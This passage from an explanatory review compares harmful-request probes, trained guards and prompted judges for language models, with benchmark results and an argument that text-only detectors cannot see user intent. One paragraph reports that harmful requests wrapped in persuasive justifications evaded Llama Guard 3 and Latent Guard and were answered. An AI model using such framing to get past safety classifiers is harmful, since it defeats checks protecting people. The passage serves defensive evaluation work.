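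The probe trained on 43 categories is probably the most useful to an operator, since it did well without any matched training pairs. With a threshold from its own reference data, it caught 66 to 68 of the 70 harmful requests and flagged 11 to 18 of the 70 harmless ones. On the other three sets, it caught 81% to 91% of harmful requests and flagged 5% to 14% of harmless ones. Schwarz chose this probe for the threshold test after seeing how well it ranked the pairs, so the results may be optimistic. He had also changed the prompt format and how tokens were combined, so the training data may not fully explain the probe's performance.

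The paper's title refers to the combination of strong results on broad data, much weaker ranking on matched pairs, and large errors even with a new threshold. Three of the five main probes met all of Schwarz's criteria for this pattern, and the evidence for the other two was mixed. He concludes that these probes can detect a risky subject but can't be relied on to separate harmful help from legitimate work on it. He doesn't claim that the activations lack the information needed to separate the two, and the results after better training suggest they contain much of it.

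### Guards on the same kinds of request

Neither Tsatsos nor Schwarz tested a trained guard, and word counts are a poor substitute for one. The nearest evidence in Schwarz's study is a check of his labels. He gave GPT-5.6, a general model from OpenAI, each of the 900 requests in his four sets separately, with the labelling rule but without his labels. Its labels matched his on 94.2% of the requests. Most of its other answers were "uncertain", and only 18 requests received the opposite label. GPT-5.6 therefore labelled at most 4% of the legitimate requests harmful, while the main probes flagged between 46% and 100% of them, depending on the set and the model.

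The judge had an advantage in this comparison because it had the exact rule behind the labels and is probably much larger than the models Schwarz probed. The comparison still shows that the text of the requests usually contains enough information to recover his labels. GPT-5.6 also found that the paired requests were imperfectly matched. It judged their topic to be the same 93% of the time, but their form only 72% of the time.

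Another test avoids the difference in size by comparing Qwen 2.5 32B with a probe on its own activations. Schwarz showed the model 151 pairs from the other sets, each in both orders, and asked which request would be more harmful. The model chose correctly in both orders for 144 pairs, while the probe ranked 132 pairs correctly. The model could therefore make some distinctions that its AdvBench-trained probe missed, though seeing both requests at once may have made the task easier.

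Trained guards have done well on XSTest. WildGuard scored an F1 of 94.6 in tests by Lek and colleagues, which means at most about 23 mistakes if they used all 450 prompts. Tsatsos's best probe had an AUC of 0.931. It would make about 66 mistakes at its best threshold if its scores for harmful and harmless prompts followed bell curves of equal width. This suggests that WildGuard is clearly more accurate, but it was trained on far more data than the probe's few hundred prompts, and XSTest is public.

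That lead may not extend to OR-Bench. Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues found in *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (2026) that WildGuard flagged 75% of OR-Bench's harmless prompts, compared with 29% to 42% for Tsatsos's base-model probes. But the probes missed 19% to 41% of the toxic prompts, and a guard with a lower threshold could flag more harmless prompts and still be the better detector. Alotaibi and Ahmed's guard and middle-layer probe caused the same number of extra refusals on JailbreakBench's matched requests.

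A better test would fine-tune a guard and train a probe on the same pairs, then compare them on pairs from another author. Wu and Wei's collection is large enough, but they trained only probes. Their probes were more accurate on larger protected models in all five model families they studied, which is another reason to match the sizes of the models behind the guard and the probe.

### Intent that the text doesn't show

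All these tests measure harm that is visible in the request. XSTest's labels describe what a well-calibrated model should refuse, and Schwarz's labels ignore any authorisation that the request doesn't mention. Schwarz distinguishes the text $T$, the user's intent $I$ and the context $C$, which includes the user's role and authorisation, and writes the correct label as

$$H = h(T, I, C)$$

A guard has only $T$, and a probe's activations add no information about the user.

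Suppose 1,000 people send exactly the same message, saying they have lost their front-door key and asking how to open the lock, and five of them are burglars. Any detector that uses only the message gives all 1,000 the same score, no matter how large the model is or how much training data it has. It can either flag them all, with 995 false alarms, or pass them all and miss the five burglars.

Users can describe their own context, but they can also lie about it. Mishra and colleagues found harmful requests with a persuasive justification that both Llama Guard 3 and Latent Guard, the probe-based detector from Zhao and colleagues, failed to flag and that the protected model answered. There were 366 to 568 of these requests, depending on the model.

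An operator may have more reliable information, such as a verified employer or a record of earlier requests. If the operator adds this to the conversation, both kinds of detector will have access to it, but they might not use it correctly. Sadhu and colleagues studied a similar problem in regulatory compliance, where the detector has to combine a written rule with a description of what happened.

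One test uses 200 sets of four cases, each set combining two rules with two scenarios. For example, one rule might require a company to delete data within 90 days, and the other to keep it for at least 90 days. Deleting the data after 60 days follows the first rule and breaks the second, while deleting it after 120 days does the reverse. Neither the rule nor the scenario alone reveals the answer, so these sets remove wording clues much more completely than ordinary pairs do.

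| Detector | AUC | Sets with all four cases right |
|---|---|---|
| Word counts | 0.500 | 0% |
| Llama Guard 3 and Qwen3Guard | 0.50–0.52 | 0–0.5% |
| Latent Policy Guard, given the rule | 0.535 | 1.0% |
| Probes trained on other cases | 0.50–0.54 | 0–3.5% |
| Best probe trained on these cases | 0.670 | 11.0% |
| Prompted judge, immediate verdict | 0.507 | 0% |
| Same judge, reasoning first | 0.849 | 74.4% |

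Guessing would get 6.25% of the sets right. Llama Guard and Qwen3Guard apply their own fixed categories, so their poor results are unsurprising. Latent Policy Guard's result is more informative because the guard is designed to follow a supplied policy. In another test, Latent Policy Guard correctly identified the relevant clause 91% to 95% of the time, but replacing that clause with one that permitted the behaviour changed its verdict in only 7.1% of cases.

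The judge did much better when it reasoned step by step, but this required more computation, and Sadhu and colleagues tested it on only 40 sets. An operator with verified information about a user might therefore need a slower judge to use that information. Schwarz suggests, but did not test, checking authorisation, ownership and the user's role directly as part of the policy decision, so that a detector's score alone doesn't override them.
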